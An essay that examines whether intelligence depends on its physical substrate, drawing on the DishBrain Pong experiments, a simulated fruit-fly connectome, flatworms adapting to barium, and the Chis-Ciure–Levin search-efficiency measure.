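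Silicon can depend on its surroundings too. Seth describes how the researcher Adrian Thompson used an artificial form of evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how far their parts were from the power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges. This supports Chirimuuta's view that evolution exploits whatever is at hand. But it also shows that a solution can depend on physical details that the task does not require, because an engineer could design a more conventional circuit to do the same job.

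Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She uses the term to mean the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's methods. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien" kind of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. Legg and Hutter would accept an alien kind of intelligence as long as it achieved its goals.

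### Abilities and consciousness

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires biology. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, de Weerd finds that they disagree about what exactly it requires. Some think only living things can be conscious, while others think consciousness requires particular biological properties, such as metabolism, that a machine might have without being alive.

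Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalism into two views. On the first view, computers of familiar kinds will always lack some ability that consciousness requires. On the second, a computer could match all the relevant abilities of a conscious animal and still feel nothing. Only the first view implies a limit on computers' intelligence.

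To defend that view, a biological naturalist has to name an ability that computers cannot acquire. Computers are not yet especially good at acting in real time in a complicated physical world, but Schwitzgebel sees them improving and knows of no reason in principle why they should never match a frog at this. Because computers are fast and can be linked in large numbers, they can closely approximate continuous and parallel processes. Quantum computers can efficiently do some things that ordinary computers cannot, such as factoring large numbers, but people cannot do those things efficiently either.

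*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) is mainly about subjective experience, but some of its argument also applies to abilities. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith expects a brain with silicon parts to behave differently, because metabolism, electric fields and precise timing all influence neurons. That may well be true, but a person who behaved differently after receiving silicon parts would not necessarily behave less intelligently.

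Seth accepts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence but treats consciousness as something else, which probably depends on life. One of his arguments uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of *mortal computation*. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlive any particular computer, but this requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains are so efficient that their computations, if they perform any, are probably inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a similar view, biological computationalism, which holds that brains compute, but in a way that cannot be separated from their living material.

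If this is right, we cannot copy a person's intelligence into a computer like a file. We cannot copy a teacher's knowledge into a pupil's brain either, but the pupil can still learn to solve the same problems.

### A connection to the world, but no body

Another objection to machine intelligence is that a computer might be made of a suitable material for processing information and still lack something that organisms get from moving around in the world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that intelligence requires *grounding*, not a body. Symbols are grounded when they get their meaning from consistent causal links to things outside them.

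According to the paper, a system can predict the next symbol in a sequence without grounding. But motivation requires grounding, because a system that has learned only which symbols tend to follow others has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback about which results were good. None of this requires a body, since programs that learn games such as chess and Go get reliable feedback from a digital environment.

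The paper also responds to the view that only living things have goals of their own. It treats staying alive as one very difficult, long-lasting goal and suggests that a complicated enough digital goal could require just as much intelligence.

It then describes a hypothetical language model on a server that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. The model can use the internet, keep files and write its own tools. It might sell small programs, compare its earnings from different kinds of work and concentrate on the most profitable. A human helper transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

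This is a good argument that planning and learning do not need a body. It is less convincing about complete independence from bodies, because the model needs help from someone who has one. The paper also concedes that a body might be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as how to grasp an object. Its example assumes plentiful computing power and energy, so it can't answer Thagard or Chirimuuta. The paper responds to the objection that computers are themselves physical by saying that we can change the hardware without changing the result of the computation. This repeats the argument from universal computers, and it also fails to address time.

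### Any material, some materials or only living ones

According to the strongest version of substrate independence, any material could support intelligence. Putnam noted that everything fits *some* table of states under the right description, and Seth mentions Derek Shiller's worry that a bucket of water might briefly mirror the organisation of a brain. If such a match were enough for intelligence, the strong thesis would be true but useless, since the bucket could not do anything with its organisation. Thagard's example of a neural network made of toilet paper is a better test. The network would be too slow and fragile, and need too much energy, to reach any goal. The argument from universal computers supports the strong thesis only if time and energy are unlimited, and even then only for materials that could be made into a working computer.

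A moderate thesis is that intelligence can occur in any material that supports the right organisation at a usable speed and cost. Seth uses the term *substrate flexibility* for a similar idea about mental states. Objections about energy and chemistry help to decide which materials qualify, but they do not refute the thesis. Silicon already qualifies for many goals, including winning at chess and Go. These successes are better evidence than the octopus or the imaginary brain surgery because they actually occurred in a different material from neurons. They do not prove that silicon can support every kind of intelligence, but an opponent of the thesis now has to explain why silicon should fail at a particular goal.

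Someone who denies substrate independence altogether must claim that only living tissue can support intelligence. Cao and Chirimuuta give good reasons to think that only living tissue could support an exact copy of a human mind. But if intelligence is success at goals, the claim requires an ability that no other material could support in practice, and neither of them identifies one. Setting one's own goals, which Jaeger requires of an agent, might be such an ability, but he attributes it to self-maintaining organisation, which leaves open what such a system must be made of.

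Evidence about brains could still strengthen or weaken the case that the material matters. Seth describes new measures of whether a system's large-scale behaviour is *closed*, meaning that the system's fine details don't help us predict it. A properly working computer is closed by design. If we know a program's state and inputs, measuring the voltage in every transistor doesn't improve our predictions. If brains turned out to be closed at the level of electrical pulses, the chemical details Cao describes would matter much less to a copy. If they were closed only at the level of molecules, copying a brain in silicon would be as difficult as she and Chirimuuta expect. Researchers can also test more directly whether the material matters by changing it and seeing what the resulting system can do.

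## Cultured neurons that play Pong and a simulated fly brain

Two experiments come close to testing what happens when the material changes. In one, researchers gave living neurons the task of moving the paddle in the video game Pong, which computers can do easily. In the other, researchers copied the wiring of a fly's brain into a computer.

### Pong on an electrode array

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew a thin layer of up to a million brain cells on a chip covered with electrodes, as they report in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Some cultures came from the brains of mouse embryos, and others from human stem cells that the researchers had turned into neurons. They called the system DishBrain. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, a company that develops this technology.

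A computer connected each culture to a simple one-player version of Pong:

- Eight electrodes gave the culture the ball's position relative to the paddle. The choice of electrode showed the direction, and the pulse rate showed the distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
- Other electrodes recorded activity in two sets of regions elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
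- After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, they delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Following a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The researchers chose this feedback because of the *free energy principle*, a theory that implies living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should come to avoid misses because they lead to unpredictable pulses.

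Each session lasted 20 minutes. The researchers compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first 5 minutes and the last 15.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Significantly longer rallies later on? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 (11 cultures) | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 (9 cultures) | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signals from the game | 42 (20 cultures) | No |
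| Chips containing fluid but no cells | 80 (6 chips) | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

The test statistic *t* was 10.44 for human neurons and 6.15 for mouse neurons. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average gain of about 0.9 standard deviations for human neurons and 0.6 for mouse neurons, using the standard deviation of the gain across sessions. These effects are sizeable, but they come from only 20 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent sessions would provide. The human neurons also did worse than the empty chips in the first 5 minutes, but in the last 15 minutes both kinds of neurons had longer rallies than every control group.

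Moving the paddle more does not explain the improvement, because the random noise moved it most and did no better than the other controls. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve either.

In a further experiment of 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Rallies became significantly longer only in cultures that received the full feedback. Cultures that received silence after a miss did less well, and those that received no feedback, because the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle, did worst.

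These conditions also differed in the amount and kind of stimulation, so Kagan and colleagues call some of their conclusions tentative. They suggest testing stimulation that does not depend on the culture's activity. For example, an experimenter could record the signals one culture receives and play them to another. If the second culture's activity came to follow the ball just as well, stimulation alone would explain the improvement.

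The cultures seemed to start learning afresh in each new session. The researchers think this is unsurprising because the cells came from the cortex, which does not specialise in long-term memory.

It is also unclear what the culture's goal was. It received only pulses, and a programmer could display the same signals as a different game. We could say that its goal was to hit the ball or to avoid random pulses. Hitting the ball was the only way to avoid them, so we cannot use the experiment to distinguish these goals, as with the mouse and its cheese.

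### Is it intelligent or sentient?

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused an argument. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 authors, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, despite favourable media coverage. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, many neuroscientists rejected the claim that the neurons had shown "sentience", "goal-directed behavior" or "intelligence". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons*, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones said more plainly that the networks had changed their firing patterns in response to the virtual ball.

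Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a modest technical sense. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Kagan also told Scientific American that the cultures show no signs of consciousness. In the reply, he and his colleagues admitted that the original paper had left out some earlier research, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. They defended the word "intelligence" by citing Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, many of which they said agreed with the paper's usage.

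The critics have the stronger case about "sentience". Seth avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. A definition inside a paper does little to help people who see only the title.

Calling the cultures intelligent is easier to defend if intelligence means success at goals, but they would have only a very small degree of it. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, and the cultures improved at one game over 20 minutes. A programmer could do better with one line of code that moves the paddle towards the ball, much as the torpedo turns towards a ship. DishBrain is interesting because nobody gave the neurons this rule.

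### Neurons against learning algorithms

In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues on the DishBrain team also compared the cultures with computer programs. The programs used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, which learn from rewards and had performed well on Atari games. A culture played about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so each program also got 70. The researchers trained 150 copies of each algorithm and compared them with 174 sessions of human neurons and 110 of mouse neurons.

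The cultures reached the longest average rallies, and only they improved significantly on that measure. But with one type of input, A2C had a larger share of long rallies than the human neurons in the last 15 minutes.

Khajehnejad and colleagues tried three types of input because a program that receives a whole image has more information to learn from but also more to sort through. None of the three matches the input the cultures received.

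| Player | Input | Does it show where the paddle is? |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Ball's position relative to the paddle | Not needed |
| Program with images | Changes in 40 × 40 pixels since the last frame | Only if the paddle moves |
| Program with four coordinates | Changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates | No, only how far it moved |
| Program with ball position | Ball's height, from 1 to 8, and its distance | No |

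The researchers designed the last type to be as similar as possible to the cultures' input, but it lacks information the program needs. If the ball is at height 6, a paddle at height 3 should go up and a paddle at height 8 should go down. The program gets the same numbers in both cases, while the culture gets pulses from different electrodes, so the culture can succeed by learning which way to move for each electrode. This may help explain why all three algorithms did worse when they received less input. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the comparison, also reports that the algorithms came closest to the cultures when they received images.

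Whether the cultures or the algorithms did better also depends on the measure. The cultures learnt from fewer rallies, which researchers call higher *sample efficiency*. But when the algorithms played tens of thousands of games using images, all three overtook the cultures. At the cultures' pace, 20,000 rallies would take almost four days, but the cells could not tolerate sessions longer than about an hour and a half and did not reliably remember what they had learnt. A computer can play faster, so a comparison by time would depend heavily on its speed.

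The researchers expect the cultures to use less energy, since living neurons need very little, but they did not measure it. A fair measurement would have to include the energy used by the incubator that keeps the cells warm and by the chip and computer that run their game.

The researchers changed the learning method and the material together, so this comparison does not count against substrate independence. To do that, it would have to show that the same method worked only in living cells. They also tested a program based on *active inference*, a theory of behaviour derived from the free energy principle, and it learnt faster than the standard algorithms on an ordinary computer. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the method. The researchers suggest that matching biological learning may require a different material as well as different algorithms, and their results do not rule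 this out.

The 2025 paper also reports that between the first and last two minutes of play, activity at different places on the chip became more closely correlated, and the network became less divided into separate groups. Neither change occurred in cultures at rest. This fits the idea that the cultures were learning, but the stimulation itself might have caused the changes, since resting cultures received no pulses.

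Interest has since moved to harder games. In a blog post about cultured human neurons playing the shooting game *Doom*, Yalın (2026) asks what to call such a system. It is not artificial, because the neurons are real, but it has no body, childhood or language. A definition of intelligence based on goals avoids this problem, but we would still need controls like DishBrain's to tell whether the neurons had learnt to play or only produced movements that looked like playing.

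### The wiring of a fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, changed the material in the opposite direction, from living neurons to a computer model. They built the model from an adult fruit fly's *connectome*, a map of the neurons in its brain and the connections between them. The model has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections, or synapses.

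Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rules, known as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* model. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts (mV). Signals from other neurons change its input *g*, which moves the voltage up or down. Both then leak back towards their resting values:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) ÷ 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* ÷ 5

Time is in milliseconds. When a neuron's voltage reaches −45 mV, it fires and its voltage returns to −52 mV. After 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds 0.275 mV to another neuron's input for every excitatory synapse connecting the two neurons, or subtracts 0.275 mV for every inhibitory one.

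Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike adds 27.5 mV to the second neuron's input, but because of the leaks, its voltage rises only to about −47.7 mV and it doesn't fire. If another spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, the voltage passes −45 mV and the neuron fires.

The researchers did not train the model. They took the connections from the map, used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and copied most of the other numbers from earlier research. The only number they could adjust was the strength of a synapse, which they set to 0.275 mV.

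The simulated fly brain leaves out a great deal, including neuron shapes, direct electrical connections between neurons, differences between receptors, and the longer-range chemical signals called neuropeptides. It does not simulate hunger or thirst, and its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them.

### Sugar in, movement out

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it uses to feed. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and monitored MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The computer and the simulated neurons were the same in both cases, so the result depended on how the neurons were connected.

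The researchers then checked the model against living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis moved.

| Model's prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Will move | 10 | 1 |
| Will not move | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Always predicting no movement would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent, so better evidence of the model's accuracy is that it found 10 of the 14 types that did cause movement, with only one false alarm.

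The researchers checked 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the large test of 106 types, the figure was 84 per cent, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy when the answer isn't usually "no".

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons instead reduced the response to sugar, but not enough to stop it when the sugar was very concentrated. Experiments with flies confirmed both predictions.

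The model also worked for a second behaviour, cleaning the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron in the cleaning circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated that neuron, although one might expect from the map that both would. Living flies showed the same result. The researchers think that other neurons block the second group's signal, but they have tested this explanation only in the model.

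The model also fails to reproduce the effects of some neurons. A type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing another neuron that holds the movement back. This has no effect in the model because that other neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced, so its role seems to depend on chemistry that the model leaves out.

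Usnea is a small example of the dependence on chemical details that Cao and Chirimuuta argued for. If most of the predictions had failed like this, we would have good reason to think that wiring alone explains little. But even that would not refute substrate independence, since a more detailed computer model could include neuropeptides. A critic would need to find a function that failed on a computer however much relevant detail researchers added.

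The successes support a limited version of substrate independence. In a fly, the feeding circuit turns taste signals into a command to move. The model can do much of this in silicon with most of the biology removed. This does not show that silicon can support everything a fly's brain does, because the two behaviours are simple reactions and the model's responses do not change with learning or hunger. The model also has no proboscis to move or food to reach, so by itself it does not achieve any goal.

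### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that a complete emulation of the brain produced several behaviours in a virtual world with realistic physics. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious and calls the project a work in progress and a first step towards showing how such a brain would control a body.

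Giving the simulated fly brain a body makes it possible to test for goals. An experimenter could move the food, put a barrier in the way and see whether the fly still reached the food. But convincing walking does not show that the brain's wiring is responsible, because the software that connects brain and body may be generating most of the movement.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by connecting a simulated fly's body to a network based on the connectome of a nematode worm, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. After training, the network could control the fly's body, even though worms have no legs and their wiring cannot have evolved for walking. A trained network's ability to control an animal's body is therefore poor evidence that its wiring matches that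 animal's brain.

Shiu and colleagues' original model avoids this problem because they did not train it and its response almost disappeared when they shuffled the connections. A simulated fly with a body needs the same kind of test. If it still found food with shuffled wiring, the training or the body's controls would explain its success.

A map of the brain may also leave out part of what produces behaviour. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because their map contained the whole circuit, from taste neurons to motor neurons, whereas many other behaviours depend on neurons that run from the brain to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system, in which local circuits spread through the body work together to coordinate behaviour. A simulation that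 copied only the brain would need a substitute for those circuits. It might still reach the food, which would satisfy a goal-based definition of intelligence, but this would be weaker evidence that a fly's own way of finding food can run on a computer.

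## Flatworms and amoebae: measuring problem-solving without a brain

Some flatworms can regrow a lost head, including the brain. The biologist Michael Levin regards this as a form of intelligence, in which the cells work towards a goal and adjust when something gets in their way. Levin and the consciousness researcher Robert Chis-Ciure have proposed a way to measure such problem-solving in any living system, even a single-celled amoeba.

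### Romeo and the iron filings

Levin's idea goes back to the psychologist William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also takes the straightest path to Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James summed up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and used it to tell intelligent performances from mechanical ones. A homing torpedo passes this test only in part, since feedback lets it correct its course but not try a different method.

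James also described evidence that an animal can pass this test without a brain. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose. James did not say whether they were right. He noted that most people thought growth and development were automatic.

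Levin applies the test to growth and development. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, a review from his research programme, describes experiments that scrambled the facial organs of tadpoles. The organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they formed a normal frog face. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) mentions another case, in which researchers made cells so large that a single cell had to bend itself into a structure that many cells normally build together.

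### Growing a head that tolerates barium

Levin's most striking example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept these worms in a solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium ions through cell membranes, which neurons need to work. Within 72 hours, about 83 per cent of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, while the worms were still in barium, and by day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated it. According to the experiment's data record at DDBJ, a Japanese sequence archive, the new heads were in a normal electrical state.

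The researchers then compared gene activity in the new heads and in ordinary ones. It differed in only 1.98 per cent of 138,026 gene sequences, or about 2,700. Many of these affect how ions move in and out of cells. Drug tests confirmed that ion channels were involved. When the researchers blocked chloride or calcium channels, the original heads survived the barium. When they blocked a family of channels called TRPM, one of which was newly active in the adapted heads, the worms lost their tolerance.

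After 30 days in fresh water the worms were no longer tolerant, and a second dose of barium destroyed their heads within a day, so their tolerance had not come from a mutation.

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* asks how the cells "know" which genes to adjust, since flatworms are unlikely to have met barium often enough to evolve a response to it. Each worm may search for its own solution. The 2019 study could not test this because it mixed material from several worms, so *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) examined 12 adapted worms individually. Ten had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may have found a second solution, but two worms are too few to be sure. Worms that regrew their heads alone differed consistently from those in groups of 30 in the activity of only two genes,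 so they did not seem to need one another's help.

Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response may be built into each worm. A general response to overexcited cells might happen to work against barium, even if no ancestor ever encountered it. In that case evolution, rather than the individual worm, did most of the searching. But the results do not rule out that each worm searches for a solution and usually finds the same one, because the researchers could examine each worm only once, after it had recovered.

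### States, moves and limits

Chis-Ciure and Levin based their measure on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through possible states. A chess player, for example, searches through positions by making moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a *problem space* with five elements and suggest what these could be in flatworms and in *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that finds food by following a chemical signal.

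| Element | Amoeba | Flatworm in barium |
|---|---|---|
| States: the conditions the system can be in | Positions on its surface, divided into about 500 patches | Locations of different cell types, and voltages along the body |
| Operators: the moves it can make | Pushing out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds | Dividing and moving cells, changing gene activity |
| Constraints: the moves it cannot make | Bulges that would tear its surface | Growth that breaks the rules for where heads and tails form |
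| Evaluation: how good a state is | Energy used per unit of distance | How close the worm is to its normal shape |
| Horizon: how far ahead it looks | About 0.3 seconds | About 6 hours |

This vocabulary helps describe what is unusual about the worm. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that living things often change the problem itself, for instance by relaxing a constraint, and that this can help more than adding another move.

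The horizon is the least convincing element. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimates educated guesses and base them on physical delays: the time the chemical takes to spread across the amoeba, and the length of one stage in the division of the worm's stem cells. They conclude that the worm has far greater "predictive depth". But a process can be slow without predicting anything, as when a candle takes six hours to burn down.

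### Calculating search efficiency

*Search efficiency*, K, compares what a system spends on reaching its goal with what a blind search would spend:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost the system actually pays)

If K is 0, the system does no better than blind search. With each additional unit of K, the system needs a tenth as much of a given resource to reach its goal, so a system with a K of 3 uses a thousandth of what blind search would. The resource can be energy, time or anything else that each move uses up, but it must be the same for the system and for blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin use time in both of their calculations. They also simplify the detailed spaces in the table to distance for the amoeba and combinations of genes for the worm.

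The amoeba has to travel about 100 micrometres, or ten times its own length. An amoeba wandering at random diffuses at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 250 to 333 minutes, which averages about 17,500 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes 100 seconds, so K is log₁₀(17,500 ÷ 100) = 2.2.

The result is fairly stable. A different standard formula for random movement halves the blind time but lowers K only to about 1.9. The 100 seconds may be too short, however. If the amoeba advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, as the table implies, it needs 500 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, and K falls to 1.5, which is still about 35 times better than chance.

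For the worm, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerating barium takes a change in exactly ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They estimate that a worm without a head has 100,000 stem cells, each of which could try one combination every 30 hours, when it divides. Trying every combination once would take:

5.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 100,000 × 30 hours ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ seconds

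This is more than ten billion times the age of the universe. The real worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21.

### How reliable is the worm's score?

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe 21 as a conservative minimum, but it depends on the assumption that only one combination of ten genes works, and nobody knows how many do. The table shows K under other assumptions, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

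| Which combinations of ten genes work? | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 21 |
| Any of 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹² seconds | 6 |
| Any that includes three particular genes | 3 × 10⁷ seconds | 1 |
| Any that includes two particular genes | 1 × 10⁵ seconds | −1.5 |

Even if a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) combinations worked, that would be only one in 5.6 trillion. In the last row, about one combination in 81,000 works, so 100,000 stem cells searching at random would probably find one in their first round, and the worm would be slower than chance.

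The 2,700 genes are the ones that the worm did change, so a blind search would have to choose from all 138,026 sequences, which would raise K to about 38. But Kapsetaki and colleagues found only 132 changed genes, of which 42 had also changed in worms that regrew from tail pieces without any barium. Choosing ten genes from 132 instead of 2,700 lowers K to 8. The two studies are not directly comparable, because one examined heads and the other whole worms, and they used different thresholds for what counts as a change. Still, K does not yet measure the worm's problem-solving, because it can move from 38 to below zero depending on the assumptions.

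The calculation also assumes that a blind search gets no feedback from partly correct answers. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10 billion combinations. Someone who tries whole combinations might have to go through all of them, but if each dial clicks at the right number, the lock takes at most 100 tries, which gives a K of 8. Similarly, if every correct gene change helped the worm a little, its cells could test one gene at a time and find all ten in at most 27,000 tests. A search guided by clicks is no longer blind, as Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply, but listening for clicks takes very little intelligence, so a very simple method can produce a high K.

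Finally, the worm spent much of the 37 days building a head, whereas the time for the blind search covers only finding the right genes. Correcting this mismatch would raise the worm's score, but probably not by much, since even a search that took one day instead of 37 would add only 1.6 to K.

### Is the worm more intelligent than the amoeba?

The worm's K is 21 and the amoeba's is 2.2, so the worm appears to be about 10¹⁹ times more efficient. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to compare amoebae, flatworms and vertebrate brains on a single scale. They argue that K corrects for task difficulty because both costs grow with the size of the problem space.

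However, if the food is ten times further away, an amoeba that can still detect the chemical takes ten times as long to reach it, while a random walk takes 100 times as long. K rises from 2.2 to 3.2 even though the amoeba has not changed. A problem with an enormous number of combinations allows a far higher score than the amoeba's problem does. Much of the gap between the two organisms' scores therefore reflects the problems that Chis-Ciure and Levin chose for them.

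James's iron filings pose a similar problem for K. A magnetic bead a thousandth of a millimetre wide would take roughly 25,000 seconds to drift 100 micrometres through water by chance. If a magnet pulls it there in 10 seconds, its K is 3.4, which is higher than the amoeba's. But if a card blocks its path, the bead never arrives. A single value of K therefore cannot replace James's test. Measuring K again after adding an obstacle would come much closer, and Chis-Ciure and Levin's own definition of intelligence requires success "despite unforeseen obstacles". The barium is such an obstacle for the worm, but their amoeba had a clear path.

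K is more useful for comparing systems that face the same problem. A biologist could measure how much K falls when a drug damages an amoeba's ability to sense the chemical, or compare two strains of worm in the same barium solution. An error in the estimate for blind search would affect both scores equally and cancel out. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison. They see an advantage in having to state these assumptions openly to calculate K. They are right about this, since readers can see from their calculation exactly where the 21 comes from.

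They also hope to add up K across the stages of a complicated task, but this works only in some cases. Suppose two doors each have a lock that takes 100 blind tries or 10 informed ones. Opening both takes 200 blind tries or 20 informed ones, so K is 1 for the whole task, the same as for each door. The scores add up to 2 only if the numbers of tries multiply, for example if both locks must be right at the same moment before anything opens.

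### Saving effort or reaching a better result

An older measure ignores cost and considers only the result. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting how many possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the one a system achieved:

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means an equally good outcome is half as likely to occur by chance. If the outcomes aren't equally likely to begin with, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them.

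Suppose 1,024 closed boxes hold prizes of different values. A blind searcher opens boxes at random and may open the same one more than once, so finding the best prize takes 1,024 openings on average. Finding any of the best 64 takes an average of 16. Three other people search as follows, the first two for the best prize and the third for any of the best 64.

| Method | Boxes opened | Prize | Optimisation power | K |
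|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the boxes in order | 512 | Best | 10 bits | 0.3 |
| Follows a good hint | 8 | Best | 10 bits | 2.1 |
| Makes one lucky guess | 1 | 64th best | 4 bits | 1.2 |

Optimisation power gives the first two people the same score, although one opened 64 times as many boxes. K puts the lucky guesser ahead of the person who opened 512 boxes, although the guesser ended up with a much worse prize. (Over many attempts the guesser's luck would run out, which is why K uses average costs.)

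One reader objected in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Another, Toby, compared producing ten million identical binary digits with producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores lower because far more strings would do, but it seems much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each was right.

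K does not solve Toby's problem either. A program that repeats one digit gets the first task right on its first try, so its K is about three million, which makes even 21 look small. The commenters also imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The password gives the idiot more optimisation power than Einstein, but no more intelligence. Similarly, if the flatworm's response to barium is built in, evolution may have given it the solution without making it more intelligent.

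Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits a system achieves in a single domain. K measures something like the efficiency, but testing each organism on one problem does not show how well it performs across domains. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers this by averaging performance over many environments, though it does not account for the resources an agent uses.

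### Do cells really make decisions?

Many philosophers and biologists object to describing cells in psychological terms. As Chis-Ciure and Levin report, the philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that words such as "learning", "memory" and "decision" have only a stretched or metaphorical meaning when researchers apply them to cells. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, describes the complaint as being that researchers misapply a term or change the subject. For Adams, real cognition needs internal states that represent things, that can be wrong, and that represent a thing in one way rather than another. Lois Lane, for example, can admire Superman but not Clark Kent because she doesn't know they are the same man.

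Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another flatworm experiment. Cells in the worm's body maintain a pattern of voltages, which researchers can alter with a drug. The treated worm still has one head and looks normal, but if someone cuts it up, the middle piece grows two heads, and does so again after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore does not record how many heads the worm has now. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard it as a memory of how many heads the worm should have, and this memory could be wrong.

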